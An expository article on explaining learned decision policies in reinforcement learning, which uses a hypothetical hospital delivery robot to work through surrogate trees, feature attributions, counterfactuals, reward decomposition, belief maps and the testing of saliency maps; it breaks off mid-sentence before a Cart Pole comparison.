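# Requirements for explanations of learned decision policies

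## What is a learned policy, and what can an explanation of it tell you?

A learned decision policy is a rule for choosing actions that a machine acquires through training rather than from a programmer. Examples include the controller of a walking robot, a program that recommends drug doses, and a language-model agent that decides which tool to call next. Many such policies are neural networks, and a person can read every weight in the network without finding out why the robot stopped or the dose went up. An explanation of a policy is anything that helps a person understand why it chose an action, such as a few rules, a marked-up image, a sentence, or a set of video clips.

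The field that produces such explanations is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces interest in it to a project at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which began with systems that label data and later included systems that act.

### The basic terms

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. For example, a hypothetical robot carries medicines through a hospital. At a junction outside a ward, it chooses every half second whether to take the short corridor through the ward, go the longer way round, or wait.

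The state is the situation at one such moment, including where the robot is, how many people are in the ward corridor, and how full the battery is. Often the robot has only part of this information, which is then called an observation. For example, a nurse behind a curtain is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera image. The action is the option the robot takes. The reward is a number that the designers assign to each step to express what they want. Here the robot gets 20 for a delivery, and loses 0.1 every half second and 5 every time a person has to step out of its way.

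The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, because designers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward one minute (120 steps) away counts for about 30 per cent of its full value. The policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the Q-value, Q(s, a), as the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

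This example sets γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The robot counts four people in the ward corridor, each with a three in ten chance of having to step aside. The corridor is too narrow to turn in, so once the robot enters, it has to go all the way through. Going through takes 40 seconds, for a penalty of 8, and the expected penalty for disturbing people is 6, so the Q-value is 20 − 8 − 6 = 6. Going round takes a minute, for a penalty of 12, plus 1 for the occasional encounter, so its Q-value is 7. Waiting has a penalty of 0.1, after which the policy goes round anyway, so its Q-value is 6.9. A policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value therefore goes round.

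### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain than a prediction

Each choice the robot makes affects the situations it faces next, whereas the label a program gives an X-ray has no effect on which image comes next. The main drawback of turning towards the ward is that someone may have to step aside half a minute later. The robot's choice rests on an estimate of what will happen, so an explanation that points only to what the camera picks up now leaves out the reason for the choice.

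Chance makes this worse. Suppose that, with probability p, one of the four people leaves within the next half second and nobody comes in. Going through is worth 7.5 with three people in the corridor, so waiting is now worth 6.9 + 0.5p, and standing still is the best action once p exceeds 0.2. The robot would look stuck to a passer-by, and the outcome wouldn't show whether it chose well, because all four people may stay even when waiting was the best action.

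The policy also affects the data it is trained on. A robot that goes round whenever the ward is busy rarely goes through a busy ward, so its Q-value for doing so rests on few trials. Models that imitate a policy have the same problem. Milani and colleagues point out that a model trained on recorded runs learns only from the states in those runs and may fail in new ones.

Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds two difficulties. A trained agent often contains several opaque models that depend on each other, such as one for the policy and another for the reward. People are also bad at putting sequential skills, such as tying shoelaces, into words, so it is not obvious what a good verbal account of one would look like. In *xSRL* (2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues present a method for explaining how an agent trades off its task against safety. They conclude that explanation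 tools made for single predictions are inadequate where a mistake can hurt someone.

### Six explanations of one robot

Suppose the hospital had trained the robot to produce a two-line rule instead of using a neural network: if more than three people are in the ward corridor, go round; otherwise, go through. If that rule controls the motors, it is an interpretable policy, and reading the explanation is the same as reading the policy. Some methods train interpretable policies directly. In CUSTARD, which Milani and colleagues describe, the designers add choosing which feature to test next to the agent's actions, and the agent ends up with a decision tree. Making a policy readable can worsen its performance. For example, another method trains a "soft" tree with gradual branches, which performs worse when its designers convert it into an ordinary tree with yes-or-no branches.

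Now suppose that a network steers the robot and that an engineer has trained the two-line rule to copy it. The wording of the rule is the same, but it is now a surrogate for the network. VIPER, a widely used method for training surrogates, trains a series of decision trees on the network's choices and draws more examples from states where the worst action would greatly reduce the reward. A surrogate can be wrong about the network, and this one is, because the rule never outputs "wait" and the network sometimes does.

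A feature attribution gives each input a score. One way to compute the scores is to hide an input and measure how much the output changes. Setting the number of people to zero raises the Q-value of going through the ward from 6 to 12, so the count of people gets a score of 6. Blanking out the battery reading doesn't change the Q-value, so the battery gets 0. If the count is replaced with an average of two people instead of zero, its score falls to 3, so a score means little unless you know how it was computed. For policies that take images as input, researchers blur one patch of the image at a time and draw the scores over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map.

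A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have led the robot to act differently. For example, if there had been three people in the corridor instead of four, the robot would have gone through the ward. The explanation doesn't include weights or reasons. Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that work on policies has used this form rather little.

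Reward decomposition explains a choice in terms of the goals the designers built into the reward. Both routes earn 20 points for delivering the medicine. Going round loses 12 points for time and 1 for disturbance, while going through loses 8 and 6. The robot takes the slower route because the reduction in disturbance outweighs the extra time. This comparison is possible because the designers split the reward into a sum of meaningful parts, R(s, a) = ΣR_c(s, a), one for each type of reward c. The Q-value then splits the same way, Q(s, a) = ΣQ_c(s, a). In the versions that Milani and colleagues review, the designers make the split before training, so a hospital that bought the robot ready-made might not have this option.

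The last form, the policy summary, shows a selection of situations and what the robot does in them. A common selection method ranks states by the gap between their best and worst Q-values, then drops near-duplicates. The junction with four people scores 1 by this measure. The same junction at three in the morning, with both routes empty, scores 4 (12 for going through, 8 for going round), so the method picks the empty ward before the crowded one. A ward manager who worries about crowds might well prefer the opposite order. A summary can also be a graph that groups similar states into nodes and shows the likely moves between them, and Shefin and colleagues build on that version.

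Plain English is not on this list because it is a way of delivering an explanation, and any of the six can be expressed in a sentence. Vouros distinguishes an explanation's content from how it is presented. This distinction matters in practice because some systems learn to produce sentences from examples of how people explain actions, and Milani and colleagues warn that these sentences may be plausible without having any connection to how the agent decided.

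### One action, one run, the whole policy

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain, and finds three targets: a single action in a given situation, a particular sequence of interactions, and the policy as a whole. Attributions, counterfactuals and reward decompositions mostly serve for single actions. Surrogates, interpretable policies and summaries describe the whole. (One can of course look up a single action in a decision tree, but Saulières files trees under the whole policy, since a readable policy is the main thing they yield.)

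A question can also be about a sequence of decisions. Suppose yesterday's delivery to the children's ward came four minutes late, and the pharmacist wants to know why. The delay probably came from a stretch of the run in which the robot waited three minutes behind a parked bed and then took the long way. Each of its several hundred choices could still have been normal on its own. One method for answering such questions, EDGE, learns which time steps contributed to the final reward.

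The most common mistake is to apply an answer about one target to another. "Three people instead of four" was true of one moment. An operator who concludes that the robot never enters a corridor with four people in it will be wrong when the long way is closed. Vouros also separates explaining a model from inspecting it, which means displaying its internal quantities. A screen that shows 6, 7 and 6.9 allows inspection and may be exactly what an engineer needs, but it does not by itself give anyone an understanding of the policy.

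### What researchers require of an explanation

An explanation can be true and still be useless to the person who receives it. Vouros puts the requirements in three groups. The information must be accurate, fit the purpose and the setting in which the system runs, and respect operational and ethical limits. The limits he lists include time, privacy, security, the sensitivity of the information, its possible use for harm, and fairness between groups.

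He writes for operators, who must judge when to trust an agent, when to take control from it and when to correct it, and the list reflects their needs. He wants explanations in the language of the operator's trade, and he considers a long explanation in an emergency a reason to reject the system. He also distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is whether the action was a good one, from descriptive accuracy, which is whether the explanation identifies what caused the action. An explanation of a bad decision can still be descriptively accurate.

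Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, had gone about it by collecting. They searched the literature, in computer science and in the social sciences, for properties that other researchers had demanded of explanations or had tacitly relied on, and arranged 36 of them as a form to fill in for each method. It has five dimensions:

- Functional, with nine items, covers what kind of problem and model the method suits and how much computing it needs.
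- Operational, with ten, covers how people interact with it, who they are and what the explanation is for.
- Usability, with eleven, includes soundness (whether the explanation is true of the model), completeness (how much of the model it covers), brevity, and whether the reader can act on it.
- Safety, with four, covers leaks of data or of the model itself, misuse, the consistency of explanations, and their quality where the model itself is unsure.
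- Validation, with two, asks for user studies and for synthetic experiments.

"Operational" has different meanings in the two works. Vouros treats time and privacy as operational constraints. Sokol and Flach class computing time as a functional requirement and privacy as a safety requirement, and use "operational" for requirements about interaction with the user.

Shefin and colleagues give a shorter list, focused on safety. A method should explain the whole policy, explain individual steps, be easy to read (preferably in natural language), pass tests of its fidelity to the policy, and show how decisions change when somebody attacks the agent. It should also help developers debug, test and patch. The list introduces the researchers' own method, which may be why it includes only things that method attempts.

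| | Sokol and Flach | Vouros | Shefin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Soundness and completeness | Accuracy of the information given | Fidelity, checked by tests |
| Purpose and audience | Any audience, to be stated | Mainly operators | End users and developers |
| Time | Computing cost | A constraint | Not listed |
| Privacy and security | Leaks and misuse | Constraints | Attacks on the agent, but not leaks |
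| Ethics | Fairness, as one possible use | A requirement | Not listed |

Researchers agree on what to require of an explanation, but not on how to measure it. Qing and colleagues offer another set of criteria, which includes whether people can predict the agent's actions, how confident they feel, how well the agent performs, and the fidelity and robustness of the explanation. They report no consensus on how to measure these. Of the 21 works in their table of interpretable policies, 18 were assessed only on the agent's performance and on a description of what the explanation looks like. One of the 21 tested whether people could predict the agent's actions.

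It is also unclear how well any general list of requirements carries over to policies. Sokol and Flach wrote theirs for predictive systems, with reinforcement learning as one option to select, and their worked example is LIME, a method that explains single predictions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues more broadly that recent evaluation frameworks mostly suit feature attributions for static predictions and do not apply directly to agents in changing environments. For example, Sokol and Flach suggest measuring completeness as the share of all instances to which an explanation applies. For a classifier, those instances can be a fixed data set, but for the robot they depend on where it goes. A policy that avoids busy wards will produce very few instances from them.

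## What makes an explanation accurate for what it claims?

An explanation can be one sentence long and entirely accurate. For example, one might say that a hospital robot takes the longer route when that route is open, four people are in the ward corridor and none of them is about to leave. This is true of the robot's policy, so the explanation is sound, but it is very incomplete because it covers only one kind of situation. A fifty-page manual would probably be more complete, but most of its pages could still be wrong.

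A true explanation can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a nurse asks why the robot took the long way and hears that there were four people in the ward. She may well conclude that the robot gives way to crowds. But the choice also depended on the time penalty the designers set. If the penalty had been 0.15 for each half second instead of 0.1, going round would be worth 20 − 18 − 1 = 1 and going through would be worth 20 − 12 − 6 = 2, so a robot trained with that penalty would go through the ward with the same four people in it.

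Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, treat explanation as conversation. They borrow four standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker is truthful, concise, relevant and easy to understand. They add that truth and ease of understanding tend to conflict. For example, they say the most reliable explanation of an agent would be a detailed breakdown of its code. This example confuses soundness with completeness, because a breakdown of the code covers far more than the sentence about four people but isn't any truer.

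Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is sound. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and drives away. Someone watching will say that it has gone to recharge its low battery, because a person in its place would do that, but they may be wrong. Conversely, "It is standing still because one of the four people might leave" sounds like an excuse, but it can be exactly right for the hospital robot. People who rate how convincing an explanation is can't compare it with the policy, so their ratings measure only plausibility. A test of soundness has to involve the policy itself, and the right test depends on what the explanation asserts.

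### What would prove an explanation wrong

| Form | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable policy | This rule controls the robot | Something else sends the commands to the motors |
| Surrogate | This rule picks the same actions as the policy | Situations in which the two actions differ |
| Feature attribution | This input changed the decision, or the value, by this much | Changing the input has a different effect |
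| Counterfactual | With this change, the policy would have acted otherwise | A rerun with the change gives the same action |
| Policy summary | These situations show how the policy behaves in general | People who have seen them mispredict what it does in others |
| Reward decomposition | The expected return consists of these parts | The parts don't add up to the Q-value, or don't match the rewards that follow |

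Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check. To test "if there had been three people instead of four, the robot would have gone through", an engineer changes the count to three and runs the policy once, or many times if the policy chooses its actions by chance. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, name two ways a counterfactual can fail its user: the change doesn't produce the promised outcome, or the change is unrealistic. A rerun detects only the first. "If the ward had been empty at visiting time" would pass, even though no member of staff could act on it. To check a claim that the change is the smallest possible, the engineer must also search through all the smaller ones.

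Researchers usually test an attribution by removing the inputs or moments it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025). They can also remove the ones it marks as unimportant, which should hardly change performance. Such tests matter most for saliency maps because, as Milani and colleagues observe, researchers often look at the map first and make up an account of the behaviour afterwards.

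A policy summary is harder to refute because every clip in it shows something the robot did, but it can still give a false impression. If the selection method picks a clip of the robot going straight through an empty ward at three in the morning, a viewer will predict that it goes straight through wards, and that prediction fails when there are four people in the corridor. A fair test therefore leaves some situations out of the summary and asks people who have seen it what the robot will do in them.

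### Fidelity depends on where you measure it

For a surrogate, the usual score is fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the policy:

F(g) = E_{s∼d}[g(s) = π(s)]

Here g is the surrogate and π is the policy. The bracket is 1 when their actions match and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over situations s drawn from the distribution d, which determines which situations are tested and how often each one comes up. Anyone who reports a fidelity score has chosen a d, and that choice can affect the score more than the surrogate does.

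Suppose the engineer tests the two-line rule on a normal day's driving. Open corridors account for 95 per cent of the decisions, and there the rule matches the network 99 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent come from crowded wards, where it matches 40 per cent of the time. Its overall fidelity is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605, or 96.05 per cent. If the decisions were split evenly between corridors and wards, the same rule's fidelity would be 69.5 per cent.

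A score of 96 per cent is also less impressive over a whole run. If the decisions were independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them without a disagreement would be 0.9605^100, or about 1.8 per cent, and the robot makes 100 decisions in 50 seconds. (Real decisions aren't independent. A robot outside a crowded ward faces almost the same situation for many half seconds in a row, so disagreements come in clumps, with longer clean stretches between them.)

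The consequences of each disagreement also matter. If a wrong decision wastes 60 seconds in a ward and 1 second in an open corridor, ward errors waste an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 60 = 1.8 seconds per decision, and corridor errors waste 0.95 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0095 seconds. Wards account for 5 per cent of the decisions and over 99 per cent of the wasted time. A second rule that is always right in wards but matches the policy only 94 per cent of the time in corridors has lower fidelity, at 94.3 per cent, but its errors waste about a thirtieth as much time.

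The right source for d depends on how the rule will be used. The network's runs are an easy source because they are already recorded. But if the rule is going to drive the robot, d should come from runs in which the rule drives, because its mistakes will take the robot to places where the network never goes. If the hospital wants to know how the robot would behave in a second building, the test situations have to come from that building.

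High agreement does not show that a surrogate and a policy work the same way, either. Suppose the rule were instead to go round between two and four in the afternoon and go through at other times. In a hospital where the crowds come at visiting hours, this rule could match the network nearly everywhere, although the network uses the head count and has no clock. They would differ in an empty ward at three in the afternoon, where the rule would go round and the network would go through. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, state that two systems are equivalent only if their processes match as well as their outputs, and that in practice researchers can compare only the outputs, on a finite number of runs.

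### How VIPER weights its examples

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built the difference in stakes into VIPER, their method for training surrogate trees. In the first round the network drives, and VIPER records each situation and the network's choice. In every later round the newest tree drives while the network supplies the action it would have taken, so the records come to include the places where the tree's own mistakes lead. VIPER then draws the training examples for the next tree from all the records so far, with a probability proportional to

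w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from state s when the network chooses the actions, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action available. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong choice could reduce the expected return. For this robot, the weight equals the gap used to rank situations for a policy summary, so the junction with four people again scores 1 and the empty junction at night scores 4. A wrong choice can also lose less than the weight. For example, a tree that waits at the crowded junction instead of going round loses only 0.1.

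The weights are accurate only if the Q-values are. Here they make VIPER sample the empty junction four times as heavily as the crowded one. On the designers' scale, a wasted minute is worth 12 points. If wrong decisions in crowded wards do waste a minute, a Q-value gap of 1 means that the reward or the training has not fully accounted for the delay, and VIPER will train the tree on too few examples from crowded wards.

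Bastani and colleagues also prove that plain agreement can rank the worse-performing of two surrogates higher. In their example, the network moves along a long row of rooms for at most T steps. It goes left and, one room before the end, takes a door down to a reward of T. A surrogate that always goes left matches the network in every room but that one, so it misses the door and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but collects T − α at the far end, where α is less than 1. The first surrogate therefore scores higher on plain agreement even though it loses more return.

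The first one is a better explanation, however, because the network nearly always goes left. The weighting suits a different claim, that the tree does about as well as the network. Bastani and colleagues needed that claim because they meant to verify the tree and use it in place of the network. Liu and colleagues object to using the weighting to explain the network. In their experiments on the video game StarCraft II, VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time on one task, which they attribute to a training loss that favours return over agreement with the network. Their own method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward, which raises the question of what to do when fidelity and performance conflict.

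The weighting made the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score at Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while a method that counts every disagreement equally needed 7,967. Even the smaller tree is too big for a person to use as a description. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER in general on the same grounds, saying that people can always look up the rules that led to an action but can't work through a deep tree themselves.

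A result from Bastani and colleagues shows how a surrogate with a perfect test score can still mislead about the policy. On a simplified Pong, a tree with 31 nodes got the maximum score, averaged over 50 games. A mathematical check of all the allowed starting positions then found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault, though they could not tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and the check then proved that the repaired tree never loses. An engineer who used the first tree to look for faults in the network would have found one that the network didn't have, and an engineer who trusted the network because of the proof would be relying on evidence about the repaired tree.

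### What was the policy aiming for?

People mostly explain actions by their purpose. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations of actions refer to intentions. For an agent that learns Q-values, they ask which expected future states contributed to an action's value during training. They prove that, in general, these states cannot be recovered from the Q-values after training.

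A small counterexample proves that a Q-value alone cannot reveal which outcome an agent is planning for. An agent first moves up or down, and neither move earns a reward. From the upper position, moving up again earns 2 and moving down earns 1. From the lower position, moving down again earns 2 and moving up earns 1. Without discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2. The agent stores only that number, which is equally consistent with a plan to finish at the top and a plan to finish at the bottom. Any method that infers "heading for the top" from the 2 will therefore be wrong about some agent.

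Developers therefore have to record the missing information during training. Yau and colleagues call the record a belief map, H. For each state and action it holds the discounted number of visits that the agent's learning expects to every state-action pair from then on. The agent updates it alongside the Q-value, by the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1_{s,a} + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

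Here r is the reward, α is the size of the learning step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second line adds this map where the first adds the reward. If Q and H both start at zero, multiplying each entry of H by its reward and summing the results gives exactly the Q-value after every update. For the robot's long route, H would contain 120 half-second steps, 0.2 encounters with a person and one delivery, which gives a Q-value of −12 − 1 + 20 = 7.

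A map can be wrong even when its sum is correct. In the counterexample, a map that ends at the top and one that ends at the bottom both sum to 2. Recording H with the same updates as Q guarantees the right map, but only for agents that keep their values in a table. Neural networks start with random weights, so the sum does not equal Q even at the first step. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to estimate H and judged the results useful, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame an agent for an intention it never had.

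The theorem only rules out inferring intended outcomes from the values. Anyone who can run the finished agent can still watch where it goes, but that shows what the agent will do, not what its training led it to expect. These differed in the blackjack experiment. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games stopped taking cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it had learned to expect to go bust more often than a better-trained agent did. Simulated games would have hidden this mistake because they deal from the real shoe and so show the real odds.

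When an agent can no longer be changed and its internals can't be inspected, an explanation has to rest on its observed behavior. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues provide a method for this case. They count how often the agent takes each action in each kind of situation and what follows. A person then proposes a goal, such as a robot docking at its charger when the battery is low, and the method computes the probability that the agent will reach it from its current situation. The person also sets a threshold below which the method attributes no intention. Each probability is computed from observations, so more observations can refute it. The result still describes only what the agent tends to bring about, and it covers only the goals that someone proposed.

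These definitions of intention also differ from the ordinary one. The belief map includes everything the agent expects, so it includes the 0.2 encounters on the long way round, though no one would say that the robot goes round in order to meet people. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that excludes side effects. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome for another action would make that action at least as good as the one it chose. If going through were certain to leave the patients undisturbed, its value would rise from 6 to 12, above the 7 for going round, so the robot intended to leave them undisturbed. Guaranteeing an encounter on the way through would not raise that route's value, so the encounter was a side effect. The claim that the robot intended the encounter is therefore true under the belief-map definition and false under this one.

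### Which input mattered, and to what?

Feature attributions have a similar ambiguity. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, study attributions based on a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs. One reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the result changes when each arrives, and averages over every possible order. The average is the input's share, and the shares add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. (Going through every order soon becomes expensive, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops faster estimates.)

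The shares depend on which result is being divided. Earlier researchers often applied a standard software package to the policy or to the predicted return. Beechey and colleagues also divide the agent's performance, the return it would actually get if it had to act without the input. Suppose the robot's ward is empty half the time and holds four people the other half. There are four now, but we hide the head count for this one decision. Under their method, the robot then acts as it does on average, so it goes through half the time.

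| What the attribution explains | Count hidden | Count known | Contribution of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: probability of going round | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Predicted return | 9.5 | 7 | −2.5 |
| Performance: return actually expected | 6.5 | 7 | +0.5 |

The predicted return falls because a crowd is bad news. The return actually expected rises because knowing about the crowd lets the robot avoid it. Someone who reads −2.5 as a sign that the robot would do better without the head count has taken an answer about the prediction for an answer about performance. (That the other two contributions are both 0.5 is an accident, since the two routes happen to differ by one point.)

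Two examples from Beechey and colleagues show that attributions for an agent's predicted return can differ from attributions for its behaviour or performance. In a small grid where going north is the best action in every square, hiding the agent's position changes neither its actions nor its return. Yet the north–south coordinate gets a share of −0.5 in the predicted return for one square, because the average prediction is 8.5 and learning the coordinate lowers it to 8. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is always 0 and every square gets a share of 0. This is true even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block, although the attributions for performance do give those two marks credit.

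In the third example, a vehicle turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, and both routes are equally short. The sign is therefore given a large share of the attribution for the vehicle's action and none for its performance. The explanation "It turned left because of the sign" is sound, but a city would be wrong to conclude from it that the vehicle needs the sign to perform well.

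Cheng and colleagues describe a test of attributions that removes an input and measures the drop in performance. If removing a road sign changes the agent's turn but not its performance, this test would wrongly reject a true attribution of the turn to the sign. Testing that attribution requires checking whether the action changes.

An explanation should also state what happens when an input is hidden. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with two vehicles at a junction where the sign gives a direction and a distance. Both vehicles turn right when they can see the whole sign. Vehicle A chooses at random without the direction, while vehicle B turns right if it can see either the direction or the distance. For A, the direction therefore gets all 0.5 of the credit, while for B the direction and the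 distance get 0.25 each.

Beechey and colleagues mostly fill in a hidden input by averaging over the states the agent would be in, given the inputs that aren't hidden. This keeps the combinations realistic, but an input the policy never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the policy does use. If the hospital robot's network received the time of day but didn't use it, the time would still get some of the credit for the effect of crowds, because crowds come at visiting hours. The alternative is to fill in the hidden inputs as if they were independent of the rest. The time of day then gets exactly 0, but part of the calculation depends on the network's output in situations that never occur, such as a full ward at three in the morning.

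## How accurate are explanations when they are tested?

In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Trained agents are famous for opening a tunnel in the wall and sending the ball through it, and a saliency map of such an agent can light up around the tunnel. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested whether this pattern means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it does, the bright patch should move with the tunnel when the bricks are shifted. Instead, the patch faded when the bricks were shifted left and grew brighter when they were shifted right. Moving the ball and the paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

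The map may have correctly shown which pixels affect the network's output in one frame, and nothing in the experiment contradicts that. The mistake was to infer from those pixels that the agent "aims at tunnels". An agent that had learned to use tunnels only on the right-hand side could have produced the same results.

Atrey and colleagues ran two more tests on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's own figure. They altered the score in four ways, for example by holding it fixed or by counting down from 3,000, and averaged 50 runs of each. The agent did worse to varying degrees, often because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the score stayed about equally bright whichever change they made. Correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically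 significant. A reader of the map could have learned that the score mattered, but not how much a wrong score would harm the agent's performance.

In the last test, the researchers moved five enemies closer to the agent or further away and found almost no correlation between distance and brightness (between −0.06 and 0.04 for each enemy). Observers had thought that the enemies got brighter as they approached.

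These three failures don't show how often people misread saliency maps, because Atrey and colleagues used only two games and one network design, and picked hypotheses about behaviour that looked atypical, interesting or popular. They also surveyed 11 earlier papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, of which 40 proposed an account of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 came with any further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

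### Removing inputs and measuring the effect

Most tests of attributions don't involve moving objects around in a game. They remove inputs and measure what happens to the policy's output:

1. Record a situation and the policy's output, such as the Q-value of the action it chose.
2. Rank the inputs by their attribution scores.
3. Replace the top-ranked input with a filler, such as zero, a black patch or random noise, and run the policy again.
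4. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking, plotting the output after each step.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with the inputs in random order.

A deletion test replaces an image's pixels with filler, starting with those the attribution ranks highest. If the attribution is accurate, the model's output should fall faster than it does when pixels are replaced in random order. An insertion test starts with an image that is all filler and uncovers the top-ranked pixels first, so an accurate ranking makes the output rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of the output plotted against the number of pixels changed.

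*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) used an insertion test to compare five methods on four Atari games. All five make saliency maps by altering parts of the image and watching the output. The researchers chose insertion because removal is too similar to this process. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the image, in 1,000 situations from each game.

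They ran each test with two fillers, black and random noise, and measured two outputs. The Q-value of the chosen action mostly reflects how good the situation is. The advantage subtracts the value of the situation, which leaves what is particular to the action. These are some of their results for Pac-Man, where higher scores are better:

| Output measured and filler | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
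|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity makes its maps by covering patches of the image in black. It scores almost six times as high as a random map in the first row but lower than a random map in the second. When Huber and colleagues used grey patches instead, its score in the second row rose to 2.98, but its scores in tests with black filler fell to about the level of a random map. So a good score depends partly on the map and the test using a similar filler.

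No method did well on every measure. SARFA, a method designed for reinforcement learning, was best at identifying what mattered for the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity was best at identifying what mattered for the value of the situation. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on the advantage measure when noise was used as filler, but the margin was much smaller than the variation in scores between situations. The researchers had also helped the methods by trying 4,918 combinations of settings and picking ones that did well on this same insertion test.

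A second check, called a sanity check, tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and drew a new map each time. A map that hardly changes can't be describing the learned policy. Most methods passed, but maps from Noise Sensitivity changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most influence on the decision. This happened because the method's formula added up changes across all the actions, and using only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. A map that passes this check can still be inaccurate, since it could depend on the weights and highlight the wrong pixels.

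### Does removal test the policy or the filler?

The main objection to these tests is that they give the policy inputs it would never encounter. Suppose an engineer blacks out the part of the hospital robot's camera image that shows the ward corridor. The robot has never seen a black rectangle in a doorway, and its network might respond as it would to a closed door. The Q-value of going through would then drop, and the engineer would conclude that the people in the corridor had mattered, when the black rectangle had caused the drop. Atrey and colleagues raise the same objection to saliency maps themselves, because masking pixels creates images that the game could not have produced, and the network's output for such images may mean nothing.

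One reply is to use several fillers and trust only the results that hold for all of them. Huber and colleagues did this because Tomsett and colleagues had found in 2020 that removal tests on image classifiers were sensitive to the choice of filler. Using several fillers reveals the problem but doesn't solve it, since a ranking may be wrong for all of them or hold for only one. Another reply is that a random ranking is tested on equally strange images, so beating it is still some evidence of accuracy. That is a fair defence, but two rankings uncover different shapes, and some shapes may be less familiar to the network than others.

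The most convincing test is to change the scene itself and take a new picture. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a version of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of each object, so the game itself drew every altered image. For the robot, this would mean asking two people to leave the corridor. The method requires a simulator or the cooperation of ward staff, though, and changing one thing often changes others.

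Another option is to make only small changes, because an input that barely differs from a real one is more likely to be realistic. But small changes may never make the policy switch actions. For example, slight noise in the robot's camera image might never change the head count from four to three.

### When two fidelity tests disagree

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scores attribution methods using both large and small changes to the input. It measures fidelity, stability and computing time on six games, four with lists of numbers as input and two with images. The benchmark also includes the paper's own method, TabularSHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the policy and then computes Shapley values for the trees. These attributions describe the surrogate trees, so they are accurate for the policy only to the extent that the trees match it.

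In the masking tests, which set inputs to zero, TabularSHAP had the best score in 7 of 8 comparisons on the games with numerical inputs. In the other tests, which add a little random noise to the inputs, it was best in only 1 of 8. TabularLIME, which fits a simple model around each decision, was best in 4, and methods based on gradients took the other 3. Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, shows the conflict most clearly:

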